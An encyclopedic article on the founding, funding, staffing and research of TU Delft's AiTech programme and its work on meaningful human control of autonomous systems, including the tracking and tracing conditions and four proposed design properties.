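# The TU Delft AiTech Institute: founding and institutional history

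## What is AiTech, and what does "meaningful human control" mean?

AiTech is a research programme at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft), in the Netherlands. It studies how people can keep meaningful control over systems that act autonomously, such as self-driving cars, robots and software that ranks job applicants. *Symposium and opening centre of Meaningful Human Control* (2024), a university event announcement, gives 2018 as the launch year. The university has since also called the programme an institute. AiTech spans several faculties. *Meaningful human control* (2021), by Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, lists AiTech as an affiliation for all thirteen authors, who between them also held posts in computer science, industrial design, mechanical engineering and technology policy.

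AiTech's researchers explain meaningful human control with two cases in TU Delft's *What is meaningful human control?*. In the first, a hiring algorithm misjudges an applicant, who then wants a person to consider the application properly. In the second, Uber prices jump because people are fleeing a terrorist attack, and someone should be able to lower them. Control here means having a way to affect the outcome so that people can take responsibility for it and act on it. This definition doesn't require anyone to steer the system from moment to moment.

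### From weapons to civilian systems

The phrase "meaningful human control" came out of a campaign against autonomous weapons. The British government had promised Parliament that the operation of weapon systems would always remain under human control. The Ministry of Defence's 2011 doctrine was more permissive, saying that an aircraft that fired based on its own sensors could be entirely legal, provided that the controlling system properly assessed the laws of war. Article 36, a British organisation concerned with harm from weapons, compared the two positions in *Killer Robots* (2013). It argued that promising "human control" settles little, since a human always sets some parameters of a mission. It asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks, which meant adequate information for the operator about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects, a positive human action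 to start each attack, and accountability for the result. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, credited Article 36 with coining the term.

Article 36 (2014) told delegates to a UN weapons meeting that having a person "in the loop" guarantees nothing if that person just presses a fire button whenever a light comes on. It pointed to sensor-fused munitions, which were already in service. These search an area for a target profile, such as the heat signature of a combat vehicle's engine, and strike the first match, which could turn out to be a tractor or a school bus. The commander's control depends on the search area, search time and target profile that people set beforehand. Article 36 (2016) preferred the word "meaningful" but granted that "appropriate" or "sufficient" would leave the same question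 open. States still had to define the threshold of control that the word marked.

That openness helped the phrase to spread. Many states welcomed it at the UN meeting of May 2014, and UNIDIR valued it as a common language for governments with very different technical knowledge. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, add that the phrase left room for some autonomy in weapons, which a ban would not, and spared diplomats from having to define "autonomy". The openness also let the meaning drift. A commentary for West Point's Lieber Institute, *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?*, finds that the meaning was already shifting in the 2013 paper towards a test for which weapons to prohibit.

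Most of the underlying worry also applies outside war. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the TU Delft philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argued that traffic accidents, health care and the abuse of personal data can affect people's lives as much as military operations do. By 2021 researchers had discussed meaningful human control for truck platoons, surgical robots, smart homes, medical diagnosis and social media moderation.

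These fields share the risk of a responsibility gap, in which a system causes harm and nobody can properly hold any person responsible for it. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) traces the discussion to Andreas Matthias, who wrote about machine learning in 2004. Blaming a person is fair only if that person could to some extent predict and control what happened, and learning machines make both difficult. Later writers added the opacity and complexity of AI systems as causes. Some philosophers deny that AI creates any new gap. The opposite error is to blame a driver for something he or she could not control. The researcher M. C. Elish called the driver's position in such cases the "moral crumple zone".

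### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argued that policy-makers and designers lacked a detailed theory of meaningful human control from which to derive regulations and design guidelines. They built one from the philosophical debate on free will, starting with the theory of "guidance control" that John Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. Under that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the decision process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic who cannot step outside to help someone in the street fails the first condition, however good the reasons for helping. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons but fails the second condition, because those reasons are someone else's.

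Under this theory, people can be responsible for their actions even if their will has ordinary causes. That makes the theory usable for machines, because delegating part of a decision to a device does not by itself end human responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the device as part of the process through which people act, and apply versions of Fischer and Ravizza's two requirements to the people and machine together.

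The **tracking condition**, a term taken from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in its situation. If the relevant reasons or facts changed, the system's behaviour would have to change with them, so a good record is not enough to meet the condition. The two philosophers cite an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies without error, until it emerged that it was detecting snow in the background and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

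The **tracing condition** requires that a system's behaviour be traceable to at least one person, such as a designer, programmer or user, who has a proper moral and technical understanding of it. This person must be in a position to understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. The condition is based on the case of a drunk driver, who is in no state to be responsible during the crash but was responsible earlier, when choosing to drink.

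Meeting both conditions does not make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack satisfies both tracking and tracing, which is why the commander is culpable.

### A car that its driver must supervise

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a car that can normally complete a whole trip by itself while its driver supervises. The driver may let go of the wheel but must stay alert and take over on request. The car signals this request with a message and a loud alarm, but it does not check whether the driver is paying attention. In its advertising, the manufacturer stresses how much the car can do alone.

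Applying tracking first requires deciding whose reasons count. For cars, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven always include the traffic rules, along with some of the unwritten conventions of the road, though possibly not one driver's private interpretation of them. The next step is to ask what the car would do if circumstances changed. In a fatal crash in 2016, a car in autonomous mode mistook a large white truck for sky. Tracking failed there because the car did not respond to an overwhelming reason to brake, regardless of what it had done on other days. Engineers can work on such failures inside the vehicle or outside it. For instance, separate lanes would keep a car that handles cyclists badly away from them.

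Tracing requires a person who understands the car and also knows that they are answerable for its behaviour. The engineers may know where the object recognition fails but assume that the driver will catch the failures. The driver knows about the duty to supervise but, relying on the advertising, overestimates the car. Neither meets both requirements, so a crash could fall into a responsibility gap even with an attentive, licensed adult behind the wheel. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same pattern for weapons, with programmers in the engineers' role and commanders in the driver's. Their remedy for cars includes new training and licensing, which they count as part of the design task.

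### Objections, and the step to engineering

Some specialists doubted that the phrase "meaningful human control" was useful. Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, called it "ill-defined" and "possibly a red herring" in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an article for the magazine *Technology and Society*. The phrase could mean that a human launches the weapon, perhaps from 4,000 miles away, or that a human watches it until impact and can call it off. Cummings found neither very meaningful, because people under time pressure make deadly mistakes, as in 1994, when American F-15 pilots mistook two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people on board. Cummings instead proposed "meaningful human certification", in which senior officials certify the target in advance and rigorous testing has to show that the weapon identifies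 targets better than a human would.

Merel Ekelhof objected that the concept neglects how armed forces operate, and argued in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that abstract concepts are of little use if they ignore the operational context. A version for a Red Cross blog, *Autonomous weapons* (2018), follows an F-16 pilot who bombs a military compound on an overcast night in heavy rain. Other people have already vetted the target, estimated the harm to civilians and recommended the GPS-guided bombs. The pilot typically never sees the compound, does no legal analysis, and presses the release when the computer suggests the moment. It is debatable whether this pilot has meaningful control, and Ekelhof thinks that may be the wrong question because control is spread over many people at many stages.

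Both were writing about weapons, and part of their criticism does not apply to the Delft account. Designers, legislators and policy-makers can all supply the reasons that a system tracks, so control does not depend only on the person firing the weapon. This fits fairly well with Ekelhof's idea of distributed control, but the tracing condition is harder to reconcile with that idea, because a long chain of specialists may include nobody who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. Cummings's charge of vagueness still partly applies, because the 2018 account leaves open whose reasons count and how reliably a system must respond to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that the answers vary with context and that people will disagree about the norms. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025), by philosophers working on the framework, still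 called the concept "relatively vague and contested in the legal domain".

AiTech's founders saw their task as supplying the missing step from principle to engineering. The programme promises answers to "how to" build such systems, and one of its objectives is to build, test and break them in practice. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, among them van den Hoven and AiTech's first scientific director, Inald Lagendijk, repeated both objections and added a third, that the concept offered no concrete design guidelines. Tracking and tracing had not fully solved this problem. An engineer trying to make a car responsive to moral reasons still has to find out which humans are relevant, and whether the software itself must recognise a moral reason. The team proposed four properties to design for.

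### The separate driving project

AiTech is easy to confuse with another Delft project, Meaningful Human Control over Automated Driving Systems, which started before AiTech and ran from 2017 to 2021. The Dutch research council NWO financed that project, at least in part, under the number MVI.16.044. Its six members were Santoni de Sio, Giulio Mecacci, Simeon Calvert, Daniël Heikoop, Marjan Hagenzieker and Bart van Arem. Their conference abstract, *Meaningful Human Control over Automated Driving Systems* (Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues, 2018), lists the two philosophers, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, under the faculty of technology, policy and management and the other four under civil engineering. None of the six is among the thirteen AiTech researchers of the 2021 paper, although both groups built on the 2018 theory.

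The project dealt only with automated driving, while AiTech took on autonomous systems in general. TU Delft announced three test cases: cars that either a person or a computer can drive, driverless pods, and truck platoons. Industry partners took part. SWOV's notice of two research vacancies, *Meaningful Human Control over Automated Driving Systems*, names the Dutch road and vehicle authorities, Toyota and DAF Trucks. The university's 2019 list, in *Who is in control of self-driving cars?*, includes the insurers Achmea and Nationale Nederlanden but not Toyota or DAF.

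Because the subject was so narrow, the team could try to quantify tracing. Santoni de Sio and colleagues report a scheme that rates a vehicle on four aspects, each on a six-point scale with a maximum of 5: operational control, human involvement, someone's understanding of the system, and someone's understanding of their moral responsibility for it. Each aspect takes the score of the best-placed person, and no aspect can score higher than the one before it, so one low score lowers the overall result. A car with both manual and automated modes scored 5 for control, 4 for involvement, and 2 for each kind of understanding, which gave it 2 out of 5 overall.

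These ratings are subjective, but the low marks fit what eleven Dutch driving examiners told the team. They said that nobody is, or feels, responsible for making sure drivers understand the assistance features in their cars. The project tested little of this on the road, and most of its applications were desk research and simulation. The pandemic reduced a planned large simulator study to two single-participant trials, which the lead researchers carried out on themselves.

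## Who founded AiTech, who paid for it and who directed it?

Two Delft professors, the computer scientist Inald Lagendijk and the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven, developed the idea for AiTech at the request of the university's leadership. The fullest account of the founding is *Human control of artificial intelligence*, an article in the university newspaper, Delta, that also ran in the alumni magazine, *Delft Outlook*. It relies heavily on Lagendijk, so it largely gives the founders' version.

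### From the rector's question to a programme

The VSNU, the association of Dutch universities, had launched a research programme called Digital Society in response to the upheaval that digitisation was causing. Karel Luyben, then rector magnificus (the academic head of TU Delft), asked Lagendijk and van den Hoven whether and how the university could contribute. Lagendijk held a chair in computing-based society. Van den Hoven studied the ethics of information technology and was one of the two philosophers who formulated the tracking and tracing conditions.

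The two walked around the campus and found AI already in use in decision-support software, robots, drones and nearly self-driving cars. The researchers they spoke to were enthusiastic, but when questioned more closely, most were not entirely sure how their systems worked or what an error in the input or processing would lead to. Delta does not say how many people they questioned, so the tour is better evidence of what convinced the founders than of how well Delft's engineers understood their systems.

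The tour also shaped AiTech's focus on engineering. Lagendijk noted that institutions were issuing codes of conduct, but few people were working out how to meet them technically.

Professors Elisa Giaccardi from industrial design and Martijn Wisse from mechanical engineering then joined, giving the programme one professor from each of four faculties. Luuk Mur joined as secretary. Electric car charging shows why the founders wanted designers as well as engineers and a philosopher. If the grid cannot charge every car at once, a system has to choose between, say, a subscriber who pays extra, a doctor and a neighbour who starts work early, and someone has to persuade all three that the choice is fair.

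The job advertisement for AiTech's first researchers, TU Delft's *Postdoctoral Researcher on Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Intelligent Systems*, describes the founding more briefly, with the Executive Board having "instigated" the programme. The two accounts are compatible, since the rector of a Dutch university sits on its board. They differ more on what AiTech was. Delta writes of TU Delft's "contribution to the AiTech research programme", as if other universities were taking part, whereas the advertisement calls AiTech the university's own programme. The advertisement's description fits everything that followed, since all the money and all the professors came from Delft.

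The same advertisement dates AiTech's founding to 2018. It ran from 31 July to 26 August, and a copy on another university site, Delft Design for Values' *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Intelligent Systems* (2018), is dated 27 August 2018. Delta's article appeared in an October issue, probably in 2018, since it describes the recruitment as still under way. TU Delft's staff page *Prof.dr.ir. R.L. (Inald) Lagendijk* also dates Lagendijk's directorship from 2018, and the university's 2024 invitation to the opening of the successor centre gives the same year. AiTech therefore had a name, a mission and money for eight posts by the end of July 2018. None of these sources gives the day the board approved it. Preparation began before 2018, since Delta puts the launch of the VSNU programme two years before its article, around 2016, and Luyben had left office by the time the article appeared.

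### Two million euros and eight posts

AiTech started with 2 million euros. The Executive Board allocated half from central funds, and the four participating faculties supplied the other half. Delta does not say how the faculties divided their share.

The money was for eight postdoctoral researchers for two years each, or at most 125,000 euros per post per year. The posts may have cost less, because the same budget may also have covered the secretary, events and the AiTech Centre, an office on Delft's Construction Campus. The sum was modest compared with the large Dutch research grants of the time. Jonker's *Research Projects & Programmes* describes a national project on combining human and machine intelligence, granted in 2019, that received 20 million euros.

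AiTech designed the posts so that researchers would work outside their own departments. Professors from two faculties would supervise each researcher, who would divide the working week between both faculties and the AiTech Centre. Applicants could come from artificial intelligence, control engineering, interaction design, the ethics of technology or other fields, preferably a combination of them. Each had to submit a three-page proposal that met three criteria set by AiTech, rather than apply to work on a professor's existing project.

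No later budget for AiTech is on record. The original funding for a two-year post that began in 2019 would have run out in about 2021, yet AiTech still had a scientific director in 2024. AiTech's main joint publication, the December 2021 paper by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, lists no funder in its acknowledgements. The professors' faculties presumably paid their salaries, in which case AiTech could have continued with very little money of its own. It may equally have received a second allocation that the university never announced.

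### Five researchers for eight posts

Recruitment was slow. The advertisement closed in August 2018, though AiTech said it would keep reviewing applications until it had filled the posts. One of the successful candidates, Arkady Zgonnikov, started in June 2019, according to TU Delft's *Dr. A. (Arkady) Zgonnikov*. TU Delft's *1st AiTech Symposium* reports that AiTech had five projects under way when it held its first public symposium on 26 September 2019. TU Delft's timetable for the day shows who was behind the projects, and the 2021 paper gives their faculties.

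| Researcher | Faculty | Subject of the symposium talk |
|---|---|---|
| Evgeni Aizenberg | Electrical engineering, mathematics and computer science | Designing for human rights in AI |
| Luciano Cavalcante Siebert | Electrical engineering, mathematics and computer science | Uncertainty as a driving force towards meaningful human control |
| Maria Luce Lupetti | Industrial design engineering | "Embodied manifestos" of partnerships between humans and AI |
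| Niek Beckers | Mechanical engineering | Measuring users' trust in intelligent systems |
| Arkady Zgonnikov | Mechanical engineering | Predictability of interactions between humans and AI |

Van den Hoven's faculty, Technology, Policy and Management, is missing from the table, but the cross-faculty arrangement still gave it a share in the work. Aizenberg, a researcher in intelligent systems, and van den Hoven, an ethicist, wrote *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (2020) together, both with an AiTech affiliation. However, the programme's philosophical side had no postdoc of its own.

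The faculty tried to fill that gap in 2020 by advertising *Intelligent systems adhering to human responsibility and normative constraints*, a vacancy listed as an AI Tech postdoc, for a philosopher with a strong affinity for computer science. The deadline was 26 April. The terms were tighter than in 2018, with one year guaranteed and a possible extension to two. The faculty also defined the subject more closely, as the problem of how to turn principles of moral responsibility into something that a computational model can use.

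Herman Veluwenkamp fits this description well. According to a University of Groningen profile, he spent years as a software developer for telecommunications companies before turning to philosophy, and he received his doctorate in 2020. He later became an assistant professor at Groningen. The 2021 paper lists him under both AiTech and van den Hoven's faculty. He likely held this post, though no source confirms it.

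The paper has one more author who was not a professor in the core team, Deborah Forster, whose only affiliation there is AiTech. Forster may have held another of the eight posts or worked under a different arrangement. Counting both Forster and Veluwenkamp brings the total to seven, and no eighth researcher appears in the sources. The sources also don't show eight postdocs working at the same time. Zgonnikov, for example, left his post in November 2020, after seventeen months, for an assistant professorship at TU Delft. The university therefore kept him, but AiTech lost some of the time it had budgeted for.

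### The core team

The group of professors who steered AiTech also changed. Wisse, one of the four professors in Delta's account, is not listed on the 2019 symposium programme or in the byline of the 2021 paper. David Abbink, from the same faculty, is listed in both. He spoke at the symposium about engineering systems under meaningful human control, and two weeks later, on 8 October 2019, TU Delft called him a core team member in a news item about a prize. Abbink may have replaced Wisse as the representative of mechanical engineering, but the university seems never to have announced a change.

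Two computer science professors, Catholijn Jonker and Geert-Jan Houben, had joined by the time of the 2021 paper. Jonker studies teams of people and software agents, including what each needs to know about the other, and describes herself as a member of AiTech's management board. She and van den Hoven had founded the Delft Design for Values institute in 2017. Houben was also the university's pro vice rector for AI, data and digitisation, according to Delta's *AI is here to stay, but how can we avoid undesirable consequences?*. Alessandro Bozzon was also a later member of the core team, but he was not an author of the 2021 paper.

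Lagendijk, van den Hoven and Giaccardi stayed throughout these changes. All three founding members signed the 2021 paper, so the group seems to have expanded rather than replaced its founders.

### Lagendijk, 2018 to 2021

Lagendijk was AiTech's scientific director from 2018 to 2021, according to his staff page, which doesn't give months. He had worked in signal processing, on image compression, digital watermarks and ways of computing with data while keeping it private. He headed the university's department of intelligent systems from 2011 to 2018.

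AiTech was one of many posts he held. In 2018 he became coordinator of the VSNU's Digital Society programme, which had prompted Luyben's question. He sat on the taskforce that the Ministry of Economic Affairs and the employers' federation VNO-NCW commissioned to set up the Dutch AI Coalition, and later on the coalition's strategy team. He also led a national project on the responsible use of big data, which ran for the same years as his AiTech term.

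Lagendijk's most visible national task in this period was the first Dutch research agenda for artificial intelligence, AIREA-NL. He chaired the team of forty AI scientists that wrote it for NWO, the national research council. On 14 November 2019 he presented it to NWO's president, Stan Gielen, together with Natali Helberger and Maarten de Rijke. In its news item on the event, TU Delft called him "our scientific director". This confirms his role with a source from the time, since his staff page was compiled later.

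These roles gave AiTech a director with access to ministries, employers and research funders, but they must also have limited his time for it. He still presented the programme's ideas to outside audiences. Delta's *AI system should know its own limits* summarises his lecture to the Bataafsch Society, in which he argued that an AI system should recognise when a task falls outside its domain and then hand the decision to a responsible person. He said that no system could do this yet, and that both AiTech and the Dutch AI Coalition were working on building moral values into AI.

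### Abbink, from 2022 at the latest

Abbink was leading AiTech by 7 July 2022, the date of a talk announced in HCAIS's *From Human-Robot Interaction towards Transdisciplinary Shaping of Worker-Robot Relations* (2022). The handover thus took place between early 2021 and July 2022. No announcement of it has surfaced, and the 2021 paper does not name a director. It is also unknown whether anyone served as interim director between the two.

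The evidence suggests that Abbink did not found AiTech, although he is the director whom most later university publications mention. He is absent from Delta's account of the founding, and in June 2020 the university still called him a core team member.

Abbink is a professor of human-robot interaction who specialises in haptics, the study of touch. In a car, haptic support can mean a steering wheel that pushes against the driver's hands, so that driver and machine steer together and each can sense the other's input. TU Delft's *Prof.dr.ir. D.A. (David) Abbink* lists projects that Nissan funded from 2002 to 2015 and Boeing from 2007 to 2011. It also lists a 2014 prize from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, which he shared with two co-authors for a study of steering support with different levels of authority over the wheel.

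The question of how much authority a machine should have is close to AiTech's own. One of the four properties Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed is that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. The researchers suggested shared control, in which neither the human nor the machine has sole command, for situations that change too quickly for a rule fixed in advance. Abbink had built and tested shared-control systems for years before AiTech existed.

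Abbink's attention was meanwhile moving from drivers to workers. By late 2023 he was leading a consortium of 35 researchers at five Dutch universities on relations between workers and robots, according to TU Delft's *Robotics professor, David Abbink to join forces with IDE* (2023). The article marked his double appointment, under which he worked two days a week in mechanical engineering and two in industrial design from 1 November 2023. This was similar to the arrangement AiTech had devised for its postdocs. The article calls him scientific director of "the interdisciplinary institute AiTech" and of FRAIM, his research centre on the future of physical work.

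In June 2024 NWO awarded Abbink the Stevin Prize for the social impact of his research. The prize, which together with the Spinoza Prize is the highest Dutch distinction in science, came with 1.5 million euros for research and for putting knowledge to use, but this was not AiTech funding. TU Delft's *David Abbink receives Stevin Prize* (2024) gives nursing at a Rotterdam hospital and baggage handling at Schiphol Airport as examples of his research, both of them FRAIM projects. It mentions AiTech only at the end, where it notes that Abbink also directed the institute and the Centre for Meaningful Human Control that had grown out of it.

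When that centre opened on 1 October 2024, Abbink gave the welcome as its scientific director. The programme published by AlgoSoc (2024), a Dutch research consortium on algorithms and public values, lists Luciano Cavalcante Siebert, one of the five postdocs of 2019, as co-director.

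## How did AiTech's mission change, and what did the programme produce?

AiTech set out in 2018 to create technology, but it mainly produced a community of researchers and a set of properties for designers to aim for. Its stated mission also shifted towards this kind of work.

### From creating technologies to connecting people

AiTech's earliest mission statement is in the job advertisement of summer 2018. In the copy on the Delft Design for Values website, the mission is "to create technologies for managing future autonomous intelligent systems", so that these systems can be transparent, accountable, ethically aligned and lawful. Most of the suggested projects were also technical. For example, applicants could extend machine learning methods to include ethical and legal constraints, or develop metrics for human control.

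Lagendijk described the programme to Delta that autumn as a search for technical measures to safeguard human control. Each postdoc's proposal had to meet three criteria. The project had to raise awareness of human control over AI in use. The researcher had to work out what human control meant in that case and be able to quantify it. The work had to lead to a technical application.

Within those limits, researchers could choose their own route. AiTech borrowed this approach from the economist Mariana Mazzucato. In her model of mission-driven research, researchers work towards a distant goal but plan their own way there, even in competition with each other. Lagendijk said he would be delighted if the first two years produced "four or five examples" in which the team had defined meaningful human control more clearly and built it into technical systems.

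By July 2019 the stated aim had changed. TU Delft's *AiTech Symposium* (2019), an invitation to the programme's first public event, gives the aim as to "position TU Delft as a university" whose engineering of autonomous technology embraces human values, responsibility and meaningful human control. Human values were new in the mission statement, which no longer promised to create technologies or mentioned transparency and legal compliance. The university repeated the sentence on its page about the event afterwards, which suggests that the wording was not just a one-off for the invitation. The new aim is also harder to check than a target of four or five working examples, which could be counted.

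On AiTech's website, TU Delft lists three objectives: to understand what meaningful human control implies for science, design and engineering; to "build, test, break, and learn from" systems in practice; and to develop educational programmes. This list restores building, adds education and omits the requirement to quantify control.

The page is undated, and no known archived copy helps date it. Its phrases about prosperity and the sustainable development of the planet come from the 2018 advertisement, but it also uses the term "human-AI systems", which is central to the team's 2021 paper. This suggests that the page dates from around 2020 or later, but the evidence is weak because the same people presumably wrote all these texts.

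The successor centre's mission puts more weight on bringing people together than AiTech's did. The Centre for Meaningful Human Control states in *Meaningful human control over autonomous AI systems* that its mission is to connect "academics and practitioners" who want to conceptualise, design, implement and assess systems under meaningful human control. This mission adds practitioners and assessment to AiTech's and drops education. The centre also counts more people as relevant to control, adding bystanders, organisations and policy-makers to the users, designers and developers that AiTech's website gave as examples.

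The Centre for Meaningful Human Control says it consolidates the expertise of AiTech and of the separate driving project. Its *About us* page repeats the range of applications given on AiTech's website, from driving a car to pricing services. The more substantial change was in assessment, because AiTech had not settled how to tell whether a particular system was under meaningful human control.

### The symposium and the Agora

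At AiTech's first symposium, in September 2019, van den Hoven gave a joint talk with Santoni de Sio, a member of the driving project. The outside speakers were Gerhard Fischer of the University of Colorado, on trade-offs between AI and human-centred design, and Erwin Boer, on when an autonomous vehicle should rely on a human in safety-critical situations. According to TU Delft, the audience analysed examples of AI failures in two interactive sessions, and discussed what meaningful human control meant and how to intervene.

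The symposium led to the AiTech Agora, a weekly meeting open to interested researchers and students. Lagendijk and the programme's secretary, Luuk Mur, had promised in 2018 that outsiders could take part, and some did. VU Amsterdam's *Presentation at AITech Agora (TU Delft)* (2020) records a talk in November 2020 by Mario Alberto Sosa Hidalgo on how data scientists reflect on their own practice. TU Delft's *AiTech Agora* (2022) announces a talk on 25 May 2022 by Alessandro Bozzon, a new member of the core team who called himself a novice in meaningful human control. By then, people could attend in person or online, and invitations went out every two weeks.

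There are no attendance figures for the Agora, so it is unclear how many people it reached, but it outlasted the two-year contracts AiTech originally offered its postdocs.

### Designing for human rights

TU Delft announced three research papers as AiTech's own on the programme's news page, which runs from October 2019 to July 2022. Cavalcante Siebert presented one of them, on estimating people's values and norms with more confidence, at an online workshop in May 2020. The other two were a paper on human rights and the team's joint paper on meaningful human control.

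In the human rights paper, Aizenberg and van den Hoven argued that engineers often tackle problems such as discrimination without studying the people affected, while ethicists call for fairness and transparency without explaining how to achieve them. They proposed connecting the two approaches with a "values hierarchy", which breaks a value down into norms and turns each norm into a design requirement. Privacy, for instance, might imply informed consent and confidentiality. Consent could then become a requirement that users actively opt in, and confidentiality could become a requirement to use encryption that allows computing on data without decrypting it.

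These steps are not logical deductions. The same norms could be insufficient or irrelevant in another setting, and the people involved may disagree about them. The hierarchy helps them disagree about specifics, because each requirement must serve a norm or value above it. Aizenberg and van den Hoven took their top-level values from the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, with human dignity at the root and freedom, equality, solidarity and the right to life below it. Designers would then alternate between analysing the values, studying the people affected and testing technical solutions.

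The process can also end in a decision not to use AI. In one example, a university wants to automate advice on which courses to take. An algorithm may match courses to grades well enough, but a human adviser also draws out interests the student had not considered and offers support when the student is anxious. Listing both kinds of work helps show which parts a machine could take over.

Aizenberg and van den Hoven called their proposal a roadmap and left several practical questions open, including who chooses the stakeholders and how to tell when they agree. They suggested case studies in specific settings as a starting point for answering these questions. The paper described a method for building systems but did not report a system built with it.

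### The four properties

The paper by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues was the closest AiTech came to a collective result. Its co-first authors are the five postdocs who spoke at the symposium. An earlier version was titled *Meaningful Human Control over AI Systems: Beyond Talking the Talk*. The preprint came out in 2021, and *AI and Ethics* published the paper in 2022.

The team derived the properties through what the design researcher Kees Dorst calls abductive thinking, in which designers know the value they want and a principle that should produce it, but not what would put that principle into practice. Here the value was meaningful human control and the principle was tracking and tracing. The researchers brainstormed possible solutions, grouped them by theme and condensed the groups into four properties. The list is therefore an interdisciplinary team's proposal, and the paper does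 not test whether another team would reach the same four.

The team illustrated the properties with the supervised car described earlier and an invented hiring system. Applicants record video answers to set questions. An AI system scores them by linking their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice to traits such as creativity and conscientiousness. It learned these links from interviews with current employees and their annual performance reviews. The employer sets a pass mark, and the software lists the applicants who go through. Applicants never see their scores, and neither they nor the employer gets an explanation. The employer wants to save money and hopes to make the workforce more diverse.

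Car engineers use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions, such as types of road, in which an automated system is designed to work. The team added an explicit moral domain, which covers what the system ought to do as well as what it can do. Everybody knows that a hammer can serve as a weapon but that its morally acceptable use is to drive in nails, whereas somebody has to spell out the acceptable uses of an AI system.

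In the hiring case, the employer's reasons may include less discrimination and more applicants, while applicants may care most about having a say in how the system represents them. These reasons can conflict, so designers need to consult both sides through interviews or workshops and state the result openly. They must also keep the system within the domain. Aviation software offers a model by blocking commands that would take an aircraft beyond its safe limits. Moral limits are harder to program because people disagree about them and they are hard to measure. The team therefore left the difficult decisions to people, who may also decide that AI should not be used for a particular task.

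**Compatible representations.** People and AI systems need compatible representations of the task, the surroundings and each other's limits. If a driver believes the car is in control while its software assigns control to the driver, nobody may be steering. For hiring, the team singled out the meaning of competence. Teamwork and creativity mean different things in different jobs, and applicants, employers and the software need to use the same definitions. The invented system makes this difficult because it defines competence from past reviews of current employees.

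**Ability and authority to match responsibility.** The team adopted a rule from Frank Flemisch and colleagues, who study how people and machines share control:

ability ≥ control authority ≥ responsibility

People should have authority only over what they can control, and responsibility only for what they have authority over. The employer in the example has plenty of authority, since it sets the pass mark and decides whom to hire. But a manager who only signs off on the software's recommendations cannot exercise that authority, and so is poorly placed to take responsibility for the result. Applicants have a similar problem, because without feedback they cannot do much about how the system represents them.

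**Links to people who know they are responsible.** The links between outcomes and the people responsible have to work in both directions. Anyone who makes a morally significant decision about a system's design or use should be aware of their responsibility at the time. The human decisions behind any outcome should also be easy to find afterwards, so organisations have to record them. The team acknowledged that this might be stricter than the original tracing condition, but thought it necessary for anyone to be able to inspect the tracing.

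For hiring, the team suggested explaining each score by relating what the applicant did in the interview to what competence means in that job. These explanations could reveal where the people and the algorithm disagree. Under the same property, it should be possible to trace a rejection to whoever set the pass mark and whoever chose the performance reviews as training data. This is difficult because many people and several technologies may have contributed to one decision.

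Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues called the four properties necessary but not sufficient for meaningful human control. A system needs each property to some degree, and how much it needs depends on the setting.

The team also said the properties "do not immediately translate to concrete design guidelines", because the metrics and algorithms depend on the system. This is a large concession for a programme that had asked every postdoc to quantify control and produce an application. The paper points engineers to existing methods for each property, which is more guidance than they had from tracking and tracing, but it does not redesign the hiring system to have these properties.

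### Lagendijk's target

AiTech appears to have fallen short of Lagendijk's hope for four or five examples built into technical systems. The car and the hiring system are thought experiments, and the programme's own news items include no report of a working system designed to meet the four properties.

The closest thing to a prototype was a job-search platform designed by Jeroen ter Haar Romenij, a master's student in industrial design, which AiTech reported in June 2020. People would explore vacancies by the tasks involved, and employers and applicants would state their preferences in the same terms. This resembles the shared understanding of competence that the joint paper later called for. But AiTech did not mention meaningful human control or any autonomous system in the news item, so there is little basis for counting the platform towards the target.

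Research on hiring continued after the postdocs' original terms ended. TU Delft (2024) reported in May of that year on work by Aizenberg, Matthew Dennis and van den Hoven on the assumptions behind AI recruitment tools, such as automated interviews and skill-assessment games. The researchers continued AiTech's analysis of such tools and, as before, did not build an alternative.

The organisers of the successor centre's opening credited AiTech, the driving project and other initiatives with producing research, building a community and influencing important Dutch and EU policy documents, in Mondai House of AI's *Symposium and Opening Centre for Meaningful Human Control* (2024). They did not name the documents or separate AiTech's contribution from the others', so the policy claim is hard to check.

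### Later use of the four properties

The most direct later use is a driving experiment reported in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026). The research team included Abbink, two of AiTech's postdocs (Cavalcante Siebert and Zgonnikov) and two members of the earlier driving project (Calvert and van Arem). The team recruited participants between December 2023 and April 2024, before the new centre opened, so the work had begun while AiTech still existed.

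Twenty-four drivers, mostly students and academics, wore virtual reality headsets and steered a simulated car past slower traffic on a two-lane road. In every automated trial, the car headed for a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to prevent the crash. Half of these trials used shared control through the steering wheel, Abbink's speciality. In the other half, the automation gave up control when the driver pushed hard enough, then resumed it later.

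After each trial, drivers rated statements based on three of the properties, for example that the car understood their intentions, that they had enough control and that they felt responsible. The researchers left out the moral domain because it was the same in both versions. They compared the ratings with what the drivers had done.

The data confirmed one of the fifteen expected links between ratings and behaviour. The more the driver and the automation conflicted over steering, the less the driver felt understood. Slower reactions were significantly associated with a stronger feeling of control, the opposite of the expected link. The small sample may explain some of the missing links, but not that reversal. George and colleagues pointed out that drivers can feel in control when their real influence is limited.

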